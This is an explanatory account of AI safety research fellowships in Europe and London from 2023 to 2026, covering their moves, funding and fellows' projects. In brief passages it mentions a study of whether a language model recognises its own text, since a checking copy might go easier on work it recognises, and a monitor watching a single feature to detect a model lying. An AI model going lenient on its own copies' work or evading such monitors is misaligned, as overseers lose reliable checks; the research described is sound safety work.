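Developers usually train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a "loss" that measures how wrong its answers are. SGD calculates the loss on a small random batch of data, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, then repeats with another batch. One can picture the loss as a landscape in which SGD searches for a low point.

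Singular learning theory describes a different way of learning, Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the parameters and updates those probabilities as data come in. The theory predicts that, among equally good solutions, the probability will eventually concentrate on the most "degenerate" one, roughly the one with the flattest surroundings. Some researchers use the theory to study how abilities develop inside a network during training. But real networks learn by SGD, so Corlouer wanted to know whether SGD ends up at the same solutions.

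If w is the only parameter, a loss of w⁴ is flatter around its minimum than a loss of w². Both are lowest at w = 0, but w² stays below 0.0001 only within 0.01 of that point, while w⁴ does so within 0.1, so its basin is ten times as wide at that level. The theory's measure of this is the "learning coefficient", which is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A lower coefficient means a more degenerate minimum.

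Corlouer simulated SGD many times on simple landscapes with one or two parameters. He published the results the following year in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*.

| Landscape | What SGD did | Did it end up where the theory puts Bayesian inference? |
|---|---|---|
| A curved minimum and a flat one | moved to the flat one | yes |
| Two flat minima, one flatter than the other | stayed in the one it started near | often not |
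| A valley with curved sides and one especially flat point | zigzagged along the valley to that point | yes |
| A valley with no curvature in either direction | stopped on reaching the valley | no |

The first result held only if SGD took large enough steps and the curved minimum was sharp enough. Making that minimum sharper helped SGD leave it, even though this also raised the barrier it had to cross. In the last landscape, SGD stayed where it was despite there being no barrier.

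The randomness of the batches explains this. In a simplified case, a model multiplies its input by g(w), and the right answer is pure noise, so the best choice is g(w) = 0. At that point, the curvature of the loss and the variance of SGD's random steps are both proportional to g′(w)², the square of the slope of g. If g(w) = w, the slope is 1 and the random steps keep moving the parameter. If g(w) = w², the slope at zero is 0, so the random steps disappear along with the curvature and SGD stays there.

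These models are far simpler than a neural network, which may have billions of parameters and responds to data in more complex ways. Developers also tend to stop training large language models before the parameters settle at a minimum. The results show that SGD can differ from Bayesian inference, and why, but not how often this happens in practice.

Corlouer continued this work after the summer, with other funding in late 2023 and then as a PIBBSS affiliate in 2024. He thanked Nischal Mainali, another 2023 fellow, for useful discussions.

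Researchers were still working on the same question in 2026. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, found that with reasonable settings, if SGD settles down, its long-run behaviour is close to a modified form of Bayesian inference. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) points to growing evidence that SGD finds highly degenerate solutions. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) still describes it as a central open question whether the theory predicts which solutions training selects. These works show that Corlouer's question mattered, but not that his answer influenced them.

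### Matthew Lutz and Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier: groups of language models

Lutz had studied army ants, which hunt in large groups and can link their bodies into bridges that no single ant designs. He suspected that groups of AI systems might likewise do things that researchers could not predict by testing a single system. He mainly asked what a group of language models might be able to do that one more powerful model could not, and whether this could lead to new kinds of failure. He ran various experiments to look for these group abilities.

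The comparison with ants is a useful warning for anyone who tests models one at a time. But ants follow fairly simple signals and language models can discuss a plan, so a group of models may coordinate in ways that ants can't. Researchers would have to find out which lessons from ants still apply.

Hoelscher-Obermaier studied groups of models through evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. In one project, he tested whether language models could recognise text they had written. This could matter when one copy of a model checks another's work, because the checker might be more lenient towards text it recognises. He also criticised MACHIAVELLI, a test meant to measure ethical behaviour in language models, and classified ways of building larger systems around a model.

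A third fellow, Sambita Modak, studied how text changes when a language model repeatedly rewrites it, the way a biologist might follow a trait over generations. She used early versions of GPT-3, which were already dated by the summer of 2023.

Nora and Dusan described the experiments of all three but not the results. They called the fellowship's work on interactions between AI systems "early-stage explorations". Lutz and Hoelscher-Obermaier had started with a much broader question than Corlouer, and three months was probably enough to find good experiments but not to build a theory from them.

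## Why two summer fellowships moved to London in 2024

In the summer of 2024, CHERI and PIBBSS both held their fellowships at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for AI safety organisations. Neither had obviously failed on the continent. CHERI had just brought all its fellows to Geneva for the first time, and Nora and Dusan had called the six weeks in Prague very valuable. CHERI explained its move when a forum reader asked, but PIBBSS said much less about its own.

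### From CHERI to Pivotal

CHERI changed its name to Pivotal Research in 2024 because its projects were no longer limited to Switzerland. Naomi Nederlof, its director, became an adviser. Tobias Häberli, who had directed the programme, now ran the organisation with Tilman Räuker, previously a research manager at ERA in Cambridge.

The fellowship lasted nine weeks, from 1 July to 30 August, one week longer than in Geneva. Each fellow received £5,000, or roughly $700 a week, about the same as the year before. CHERI had housed everyone in Geneva for free, whereas Pivotal Research helped with accommodation costs and provided free lunch and dinner on weekdays. Fellows may have been worse off in London, depending on how much of their rent Pivotal Research covered.

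Applicants sent a preliminary research proposal. Pivotal's research managers then helped those who were accepted improve their proposals and find a suitable mentor, as ERA's staff had done in Cambridge. Pivotal was particularly keen on people with little experience but a deep interest in global catastrophic risks. Such people may need help finding a mentor because they don't know which researchers to approach.

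### Pivotal's reasons and an objection

Oscar, the forum reader, could see the appeal of running a fellowship in London, where fellows would meet more people and perhaps find mentors more easily. But ERA and MATS already ran similar programmes in Britain and the continent had few, so another fellowship in London might add less than one in Switzerland.

Pivotal largely agreed with him about the advantages and drawbacks. It said it moved mainly because Switzerland had a comparatively small network of people working on catastrophic risks. LISA's other occupants included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, and people extending their MATS projects. A fellow could meet a future employer or co-author there over lunch. Pivotal expected most mentoring to happen online anyway, so its case for London depended more on these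 other people than on the mentors.

Pivotal had also concluded that a fellowship is a poor way to build a new centre, because it is seasonal and few people stay afterwards. Twenty fellows who each stay in Geneva for eight weeks spend 160 weeks there in total, about as much as three people who live there all year. But the three residents would still be there in the autumn to start projects and introduce newcomers to one another. Gooen had already noted in 2021 that many promising researchers left Geneva.

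Pivotal's own experience is weaker evidence than it sounds. CHERI's 2022 fellowship was mostly online, so it could hardly have built a centre anywhere, and 2023 is the only summer when CHERI is known to have had all its fellows in one Swiss city throughout. CHERI also did not offer the six-month extensions that Pivotal now does, which might have persuaded some people to stay in Geneva.

Pivotal responded to the worry about neglecting the continent by saying that only the fellowship had moved, not the whole organisation. It saw significant value in having projects in different places and was considering some outside the established centres. It did not explain how its fellowship would differ from ERA or MATS.

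London has since become more crowded with fellowships. Open Philanthropy has given £230,010 to another one there, LASR Labs, which helps people move into AI safety full time. *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, a call from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, invites fellows to London from 18 January 2027, the day Pivotal's next edition begins.

There are still far more applicants than places. Pivotal accepts about 3% of applicants into cohorts of around 25, which implies some 830 applications per cohort. But many people apply to several programmes. If five programmes of this size drew the same 830 applicants, 15% of them would get in somewhere. A new London fellowship therefore adds places, but it also draws some strong candidates away from other programmes.

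A Swiss fellowship could reach people who would not apply to one in London. In 2022 Swiss university newsletters helped CHERI find students who knew little about existential risk. Some might have gone to London if they had heard of a fellowship there, but a British organisation is less likely to contact them. Oscar's objection is stronger for these people than for someone already choosing between several fellowships.

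London's advantage also comes partly from funding. Open Philanthropy gave LISA £640,000 over two years for its shared office. It gave a further £1,268,000 for general support in March 2025, according to its *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*. By comparison, Epistea's largest known grant in 2023 was $229,000. Because permanent organisations use LISA's building all year, LISA can host a summer fellowship without having to find other tenants every autumn. A funder could pay for a similar office in Zurich or Prague, but the office would also need enough organisations nearby to fill it.

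### An earlier move from Berlin

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, especially from conflicts involving advanced AI, had moved its headquarters from Berlin to London for similar reasons in 2019. It wanted to attract and keep staff and to work with researchers in London and Oxford, according to its *Our plans for 2020*.

The move was expensive for a team of six because the Center lost its free office space and faced higher living costs. It expected to spend more per employee as a result. Its 2020 budget was $994,000 for the equivalent of 7.4 full-time staff, or about $134,000 each. Some people opposed the move and thought the Center had not considered it carefully. The Center admitted that it had sometimes explained the decision badly.

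The Center's move is only partly comparable to those of CHERI and PIBBSS. An employer wants its staff to stay for years, so it has good reason to move to a city where people want to live and their partners can find work, whereas a fellow needs to stay for only a few months. The Center also had no summer fellowship to move, because it was still considering whether to start one. Its move does show that London was attracting organisations from the continent well before FTX's collapse made money scarcer. Each such move also shrank the continent's network, which gave the next organisation another reason to leave.

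### PIBBSS at LISA

PIBBSS ran its third fellowship from June to September 2024. It said it chose LISA for practical advantages and more contact with the wider AI safety community. The uncertain future of Fixed Point may also have played a part, though PIBBSS has not confirmed this. PIBBSS invited applications on 12 January 2024, according to LessWrong's *PIBBSS* page, less than two weeks after Epistea's promise to keep Fixed Point open had expired.

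Fellows now had three months together instead of six weeks. They liked the meals and the company of many other people working hard on interesting problems. PIBBSS also hired a programme director, Clem Von Stengel, who organised extra events with researchers from London. But it could not afford the closing retreat, and later realised that a clear ending was more valuable than it had thought.

Six of the eight mentors who rated the results gave them at least 7 out of 10. Eight of nine said they were somewhat or pretty likely to mentor again, and most found mentoring more useful than their normal work. These scores are good, but they come from very few mentors, and PIBBSS did not say how many others did not respond.

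Its project list has 12 fellows, one of them part time. Agustín Martinez Suñé combined language models with automated planning to get measurable guarantees about what an AI agent will do, and received a postdoctoral offer. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor in Toronto, worked on the mathematics of singular learning theory, which Corlouer had studied the year before. Two other projects show the range of the fellows' work, with one based on experiments with AI models and the other on pure theory.

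### Which features appear together?

Matthew A. Clarke came from biomedical research and studied sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting language models. As a model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list from a much larger dictionary of patterns:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

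Here b is a constant, each d is a pattern in the dictionary and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. Training keeps almost all the f values at zero, so only a few patterns are active at a time. Researchers look at the text that activates each pattern. If a pattern is active mainly in sentences about dogs, they may label it "dog". Many researchers call these patterns features, though some reserve that word for the concepts the model really uses.

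Clarke found that the co-occurrence of features is "heavy-tailed", which means that a small number of combinations appear far more often than the rest. If features were independent, two that were each active on 1% of words would appear together on 0.01%, or 100 words in a million.

Some of this is unsurprising, because related subjects come up in the same sentences, so a feature for rain will often be active near one for umbrellas. But researchers usually interpret features one at a time. If several features together represent one idea, someone who looks at each separately could misunderstand all of them. This would matter for safety if, for example, a developer watched a single feature to detect whether a model was lying.

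Later research also suggests that features cannot simply be read as a list of separate ideas. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested what happens when a prompt becomes more specific. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add features without removing those for the shovel. Large enough autoencoders behaved this way on artificial data, where the researchers knew the true features. With real language models, the active features changed in ways that did not match how people think an adjective changes a concept. The study measured something different from what Clarke measured, so it supports his general concern but does not confirm his finding.

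### Causes at different levels of detail

Magdalena Wache worked on factored space models, a way to describe causes at several levels of detail at once. Scientists often draw causes as a graph, with arrows from one variable to another. The arrows also show which variables become independent once others are known. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) explains why such graphs fail when one variable is calculated exactly from others.

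Let X be the energies of all the gas particles in a container, Y the temperature, which those energies determine, and Z the reading of a slightly unreliable thermometer. If you know the temperature, knowing the energies gives you no more information about the reading. If you know the energies, you can work out the temperature, so being told the temperature adds nothing either. Under the rules for causal graphs, these two facts together imply that the reading is independent of both the energies and the temperature. This is false, so no causal graph can represent all the relationships correctly.

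A factored space model starts instead with a set of independent sources of randomness, called factors, and treats every variable as a function of them. A variable's "history" is roughly the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors.

Two coin tosses show how this differs from ordinary statistical independence. If the second coin is fair, it has a 50% chance of matching the first whether the first lands on heads or tails, so the first result and the match are statistically independent. But if the second coin lands on heads 70% of the time, the chance of a match is 70% after heads and 30% after tails, so the independence held only because the coin was fair. We can see this from the histories without using any probabilities, because the match depends on both coins and so shares a factor with the first result.

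The paper's main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent for every choice of probabilities that keeps the factors independent. The theorem also covers cases where something else is known, which can enlarge a history. For instance, someone who knows that the coins match can learn about the first by looking at the second.

The same problem arises in neural networks, where a concept such as "dog" may be a function of thousands of internal numbers. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues were interested in using their theory to interpret networks but did not develop that application. The theory as presented covers only finite sets of possibilities, and they did not test it on an AI system. It also builds on Garrabrant's earlier work, so the idea did not originate in the fellowship. PIBBSS credited Wache with quickly producing a thorough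 formal account that was close to publication and made difficult concepts easier to understand.

None of Wache's five co-authors listed a London affiliation. They listed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, universities in Amsterdam, Frankfurt and Copenhagen, and independent research. The collaboration did not need London's network, though the office may have helped Wache concentrate.

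### London compared with Prague

PIBBSS reported more publishable work in 2024 than in 2023, and closer contact with other AI safety researchers. But too much had changed at once to say how much of this was due to London.

| | Prague, 2023 | London, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 18 | 12, one part time |
| Time together | six weeks | three months |
| Retreats | opening and closing | opening only |
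| Organisers | two, sharing about 1.5 posts | included a dedicated programme director |
| Fellows' experience | mostly late doctoral or postdoctoral | more senior on average |
| Projects | mostly drew on natural systems | more work on current AI systems |

More experienced fellows would probably have written better papers in Prague too. A longer stay gives people more time to finish, and a smaller group leaves staff more time for each person. PIBBSS also had a new executive team and board, which Nora Ammann announced on 1 July 2024, a few weeks into the programme.

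The effect on contacts is easier to believe, since LISA was full of AI safety researchers from outside the fellowship. Although the fellows had spent twice as long together as the previous group, cohesion among them was one of the main things PIBBSS wanted to improve. Perhaps people in a busy office spend less time with their own cohort, or perhaps the fellows missed the closing retreat.

The mentors' answers show no clear effect of location. Most mentors who replied preferred mentoring to their other work, both in 2022, when most fellows worked from home, and in 2024. Both groups were small and the questions may have differed, but the similar results are consistent with Pivotal's view that mentoring works much the same wherever the fellows are.

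In a fair test, the organisers would randomly assign applicants willing to go to either London or Geneva, offer both groups the same stipend, length and choice of mentors, and follow them for a few years. If half of the London group and 35% of the Geneva group later worked in AI safety, the organisers would need about 170 fellows in each city to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Pivotal had only 129 alumni in total by spring 2026.

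An easier method would be to ask alumni how they met their later employers and co-authors. Pivotal's argument would be supported if most had met them in the office or at events nearby, but the city probably mattered less if they had met online or through a mentor in another country. Organisers could also test whether a fellowship can build a new centre by counting how many fellows still live in the city a year later. Neither Pivotal nor PIBBSS has published such figures.

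### Both programmes since the move

In March 2025, Pivotal Research announced in *Applications Open* that it was switching to a "mentor-first" approach, in which people apply to work with particular researchers. It expected this to produce better-defined projects, because the mentors had already thought about which research would be most useful. Applicants who preferred to be matched later could still ask for this, and Pivotal recommended that they also apply to ERA. This gave the two fellowships somewhat different roles, which partly answers Oscar's concern about duplication.

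Pivotal has also grown. It held its fourth fellowship in the summer of 2024 and its sixth a year later, and by 2026 it was running two a year. It planned for about 25 fellows in the summer of 2026, a few more than CHERI had in 2022. Open Philanthropy gave Pivotal £663,000 (about $837,000) for its fellowships, nearly three times the funder's two known grants to CHERI's summer programme.

The stipend rose to £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows, and Pivotal Research offered £2,000 towards housing for people who did not already live in London. Mentors came from Google DeepMind, the British government's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and other organisations. Several of these have offices in London, so being there may help with mentoring more than Pivotal expected in 2024.

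Many fellows now stay well beyond nine weeks. Häberli and Tilman (2025), in *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, reported that about 70% of recent fellows had received funded extensions. This partly solves the problem Pivotal had identified in Switzerland, where fellows left as soon as the summer ended. The next edition will itself last about 15 weeks, according to Häberli, who posts on LessWrong as tobias h. Pivotal also planned a nine-week fellowship on defence against biological threats for August to October 2026.

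Pivotal lists former fellows at the AI Security Institute, DeepMind and several smaller organisations, and a few who founded their own. Some returned to the continent or stayed there, including doctoral students at EPFL in Switzerland and at Max Planck institutes. But Pivotal's 129 alumni include fellows from the three Swiss summers, and it gives no separate figures for them, so readers cannot tell from the list whether the London fellows did better. Fellows rated the programme 8.8 out of 10 for quality, though Pivotal warned that such scores are easy to game and do not measure the effect of the research.

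Pivotal raised its reward for recommending a successful applicant from $100 in 2024 to $1,000 in 2026. It turns away most applicants but seems to find it hard to reach some of the people it most wants.

PIBBSS also got more funding after its first London summer. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totaling $1,686,290 for its summer fellowship, according to Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*. That total is more than five times the Long-Term Future Fund's grant for the first fellowship, though it is unclear how many summers the 2025 money was meant to cover.

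PIBBSS, by then renamed Principles of Intelligence, returned to London for summer 2026 and then planned its first winter edition, in Cape Town. The summer terms below come from Principles of Intelligence, and the winter terms from PIBBSS.

| | London, summer 2026 | Cape Town, winter 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | three months | about three months |
| Fellows | – | about 20 |
| Stipend | $4,000 a month | $3,000 a month |
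| Housing | financial support | provided |
| Retreats | – | opening and closing |

PIBBSS has more than 73 alumni. Given the sizes of the first three cohorts, at least 23 of them must have taken part after 2024. PIBBSS names some of its alumni's employers but does not report what share of each cohort stayed in AI safety.

PIBBSS is bringing people to Cape Town, which, like Prague, is outside the field's main centres, but this time it is also keeping its London fellowship. The Cape Town and London editions are similar enough in length and design to allow a better comparison of places than Prague and London did. The winter timing and lower stipend could still affect who takes part. To make the comparison, PIBBSS would need to ask both groups the same questions about their research, contacts and where they went next.

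## Fellowships and residencies on the continent since 2024

After CHERI and PIBBSS left for London, almost nobody started a comparable fellowship in continental Europe. RICA, a Polish scheme for students, is the only known programme since 2024 that pays newcomers to do several weeks of mentored research, and much of that research has little to do with AI safety. Hostačov, a château in the Czech Republic, hosted a month-long seminar on AI alignment in spring 2026, and a residency was planned there for that July. An organisation in Berlin hopes to start a fellowship. Nothing similar is known from 2024 or 2025.

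Britain offered far more than the continent. Between mid-March and mid-June 2026, AISafety.com's weekly newsletter, *AI Safety Events & Training* (2026), announced five research fellowships of nine weeks or more with places in London or Cambridge. It also announced a three-month residency in Beijing, but no research fellowship on the continent. The continental training programmes it announced were the Hostačov seminar, the Human-Aligned AI Summer School in Prague, three ML4Good bootcamps in Lyon and two courses in Brussels for people who want to work in AI policy. The policy courses have a reason to be in Brussels, where the EU makes its AI policy, but researchers have no similar tie to a particular city.

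The newsletter did not list RICA or the July residency, so it could have left out others. Web searches for programmes in Zurich, Berlin, Paris, Copenhagen, Barcelona, Madrid and Lisbon, mostly for 2026, found no others that fit. These searches could have missed a programme in Geneva, Vienna or the Netherlands, a small one at a university, or one that ran only in 2024 or 2025.

Iliad, which organises mathematical research on alignment, holds its fellowship and month-long course in London rather than on the continent, according to *Announcement Iliad Intensive Iliad Fellowship*. Both grew out of a pilot residency with PIBBSS, and Iliad later added courses in Berkeley.

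### Student research in Warsaw and Krakow

The Centre for Credible AI in Warsaw and the Jagiellonian Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Krakow jointly offer the Research Internships in Credible AI (RICA) fellowships. Each fellow spends two months in the summer or autumn working on a project with their own mentor (Centre for Credible AI, *RICA Fellowships*, 2026). Fellows agree on dates with their mentors, so they need not all start and finish together. The programme is open to students of any subject and year, and to non-students. Applications for summer 2026 closed on 7 June.

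The stipend is about 5,000 zlotys (roughly $1,400) and is meant to cover living costs, but it is unclear whether this is the monthly amount or the total. Even if it is monthly, it comes to about $320 a week, less than half of what CHERI paid in Geneva in 2023, and CHERI also provided housing. Warsaw and Krakow are much cheaper than Geneva, but a foreign student would probably find it hard to live on 5,000 zlotys for two months.

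RICA can find mentors more easily than CHERI or PIBBSS could, because its fellows join centres that already employ researchers. CHERI had to look for a supervisor for each fellow, often in another country. RICA's two centres listed 11 possible projects for the summer, but fellows are limited to what the centres work on, and "credible AI" covers much more than preventing catastrophes. One Warsaw project would detect autism from amateur videos of children, another would test AI systems that diagnose lung cancer, and a Krakow project would predict how drugs bind to their targets.

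Other projects are closer to AI safety. One in Krakow would test how completely developers can remove a concept from a generative model. They might want to remove dangerous knowledge, but this is of little use if a differently worded request brings it back. Another would train image models so that each internal unit stands for a single concept, which would make the models easier to interpret. Clarke's work on sparse autoencoders at PIBBSS in 2024 addressed a similar problem in language models.

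The centres have not published the number of fellows, the source of the money or any results from the summer.

### A month of theory at Hostačov

The AFFINE seminar at Hostačov ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026. Its 30 participants studied how to align a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. Mateusz Bagiński, who designed the programme, had been a PIBBSS fellow in 2024, the first summer PIBBSS ran in London. His team did not expect new research within the month, so AFFINE was not a research fellowship in the usual sense, though the organisers wanted it to lead to one. It is the best documented long programme on the continent since 2023.

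The organisers set out their plans in a funding appeal, Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), which budgeted $179,520 for the seminar, including preparation and staff. By mid-February, one private funder had agreed to cover it. If the organisers kept to the budget, they spent about $6,000 per participant, or just under $200 a day. AI Safety Camp's small gathering near Prague in 2022 cost about the same per day. AFFINE provided food and lodging for everyone.

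The organisers also hoped to support about ten of the participants for another 11 months. They estimated that this would bring the total to $1,616,120, which leaves about $144,000 for each of the ten fellows. A minimal version, for an extra $60,000, would have supported three to seven people on very small stipends at a hostel for researchers in Blackpool, England, at $9,000 to $20,000 each. The organisers first estimated that it would achieve 70% of the value of the full programme, compared with 44% for the seminar alone. When a reader questioned these figures, plex, one of the organisers, admitted that they were probably too optimistic about a very tight budget.

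A month after the seminar, the longer fellowship was still only a plan. If it goes ahead, some fellows may spend the year in England.

Before the seminar began, Johannes C. Mayer, an alignment researcher, objected that the organisers had no clear idea of how to make someone good at alignment research. In his experience, newcomers avoid the hard problems by studying mathematics or other people's papers, because that is easier than thinking when there is no obvious next step. Bagiński replied that people who know the existing work can see which approaches fail and why. He said the team would try to teach research skills too, but did not expect most participants to acquire them. Mayer thought the project was worth doing anyway and became one of its mentors.

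According to *AFFINE a retrospective*, the organisers struggled to convince participants that they wouldn't be judged by their output. Participants tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted and deliver it. Abram Demski gave a talk on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it, and the organisers faced a version of this problem. One participant recalled that halfway through the month the organisers told everyone to stop, because people were paying far too much attention to visible results. In the end, the organisers told participants to work on theory and not to attempt anything they could finish in a month.

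PIBBSS had drawn the opposite lesson from its first summer and asked its next fellows for more written work. The AFFINE organisers argued that such demands push newcomers towards problems that are easy to state and away from the most important ones. They also expected AI systems to improve fastest at problems whose answers are easy to check, which would leave people to find the right questions. This is a reasonable argument for a month of study, but not requiring written work removes the most obvious way to tell whether the month was useful. The organisers admitted that they could not measure their main goal.

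Participants rated the seminar highly, giving an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. A month later, they were still in touch with 7.3 people from it on average. CHERI's fellows had expected to stay in touch with about five after their mostly online summer in 2022. A month is early to ask, though, and it is not known how many participants replied.

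Nineteen people served as mentors, including Jan Kulveit of Epistea and Linda Linsefors of AI Safety Camp. There were 1.6 participants per mentor, the same ratio as at PIBBSS in 2023, but some mentors came for only part of the month and Demski gave his talk remotely. Only five of the first 12 mentors named in AFFINE's call for applications are on its final list, so some of the seven tentative mentors of the 2023 Prague residency may not have taken part either.

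Participants learned mostly from one another. They used an app to list topics they could explain, and others booked sessions with them. If one person learns a topic from a mentor and teaches it to three others, the mentor has to explain it only once. This works well for existing ideas but less well for original research, because the other participants may not know enough to notice a mistake. For the next seminar, the organisers wanted more peer teaching, fewer scheduled events and a regular mentor for each participant. They were planning to hold it as early as the end of 2026.

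### The July residency

Hostačov, a 16th-century château about 70 minutes from Prague, planned an open residency for July 2026, about a month after the AFFINE seminar ended. Andrew Szabados and Philip Chen, who had both helped run the seminar, were to lead it. There is no public confirmation that the residency took place, and no list of residents or research from it.

The first plan, Hostačov's *An open residency*, was marked as a working draft and gave the dates as 1 to 22 July. The residency was for people working on AI, technology, governance, philosophy of technology and related questions, and the organisers expected most participants to be in or near AI safety. The organisers wanted to offer more time for sustained work than a conference does. Hostačov's *Programming from July through early September 2026* later moved the last day to 23 July and invited people to come for as little as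 a few days.

A private company had booked the château for a retreat from 10 to 12 July, which split the residency in two. Residents would have to stay nearby or join an excursion during the retreat. The Human-Aligned AI Summer School followed in Prague from 13 to 16 July, and the organisers hoped that people would travel between the residency and the school. Someone who attended all of both would have had nine days at Hostačov before the retreat and about a week after the school. That is enough time to finish a draft or start working with someone, but neither period is longer than AI Safety Camp's ten-day meetings in 2018.

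The interruption may help make the residency affordable. Hostačov also hosts weddings, retreats and a Czech youth camp, so it does not depend on researchers to fill the building all year. Epistea had no such income from Fixed Point, as far as is known, and had to look for grants and paying members. But a venue with other customers cannot always give researchers the dates they want.

Another residency was due to begin on 27 July with EA Czechia, the national effective altruism group, and to last only five days. A weekend of discussions and a contemplative festival would follow, according to Hostačov's *Residency · Convening · Festival*. AI was one of many subjects, alongside philanthropy, education and "inner development".

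### Plans in Berlin

Berlin has a shared workspace but, so far, no research fellowship. Jessica Pu Wang, a mathematician at RWTH Aachen University, founded Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) in January 2026 and at first paid for it herself, as she wrote in *Safe AI Germany (SAIGE)*. SAIGE has run a three-month online programme for people who want to move into AI safety. Wang also plans a residential fellowship in Berlin, according to Foresight Institute's *Jessica Pu Wang* (2026), but there is no sign that it has begun. In April 2026 SAIGE invited Tilman Räuker to Berlin to speak about what he had learned from running Pivotal's fellowships. A Berlin fellowship would compete with Pivotal's for applicants.

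Foresight Institute, an American organisation that supports research on emerging technologies, has a centre in Berlin for people who use AI for science and safety. The centre is part of a planned network that will share computing power, and Foresight invites others to open their own centres. Foresight's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* attributes the value of such places to people collaborating between scheduled events. Epistea held a season for the same reason, but people can use the Berlin centre all year.

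*A Node Manager's Diary*, by the centre's manager, Bradley Royes, describes its first weeks in spring 2026. Residents meet once a week to work, have lunch and tell one another about their projects, and people from AI Safety Berlin join them every second week. This resembles a residency, but residents bring their own projects and there is no cohort. A fellowship in the city could use the centre to introduce newcomers to experienced people, much as Pivotal uses LISA.

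### What changed after 2023

The new programmes are mostly shorter than the old ones and offer less individual supervision, with RICA as the exception.

| Programme | Length | Who it was for | Mentoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHERI, 2023 | eight weeks | students and recent graduates | experienced researchers |
| PIBBSS, 2023 | three months | mostly late doctoral or postdoctoral researchers | 11 mentors for 18 fellows |
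| Prague residency, 2023 (planned) | ten weeks | small teams | seven tentative mentors |
| AFFINE, 2026 | one month | technically skilled people, including newcomers | 19 mentors, but mostly peer teaching |
| RICA, 2026 | two months | mainly students | one mentor per fellow |
| Hostačov residency, 2026 (planned) | about three weeks | mainly people already in or near AI safety | none known |

None of the 2026 programmes pairs experienced scientists from other fields with alignment researchers for a whole summer, as PIBBSS did. AFFINE comes closest, since it was open to skilled people who knew nothing about AI safety, but it gave them a month of study instead of a project.

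AFFINE relied on a single donor. The first CHERI and PIBBSS summers also had only one known funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, though both programmes later received larger grants from Open Philanthropy. AFFINE had paid for its month but not for the year that was supposed to follow, where a second funder would have helped most.

No research fellowship or residency is known to have kept the same site on the continent for more than three editions. CHERI ran for three summers in Switzerland, only one of them entirely in Geneva. PIBBSS brought a whole cohort to Prague for several weeks only once, and the Prague Fall Season probably took place twice. AI Safety Camp held four in-person editions in Europe but used the same site, Louti, for only two.

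The Human-Aligned AI Summer School started in 2018 and announced its sixth edition for July 2026. It teaches ways of thinking about alignment rather than the latest results. The 2026 programme included a review of how the classic arguments for AI risk had held up over the past decade and sessions on how companies shape a model's character after its initial training.

The school has probably survived largely because it needs rooms and speakers for only four days, and a busy researcher can more easily agree to give a talk than to supervise someone for three months. Some speakers also live nearby. The 2025 list in *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* included Kulveit, of Charles University, and Vojta Kovařík, of the Czech Technical University, who both also mentored at AFFINE. Evan Hubinger, who had evaluated PIBBSS's first grant application, spoke by video. Even so, the school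 had places left in late June 2025.

Organisers of longer programmes can also plan around the school's dates. PIBBSS held its closing retreat next to it in 2022, and the organisers at Hostačov counted on it in 2026 to bring people to the château. A new fellowship in Prague could recruit fellows and mentors at the school and start the week after, but it would still need money for the rest of the summer.
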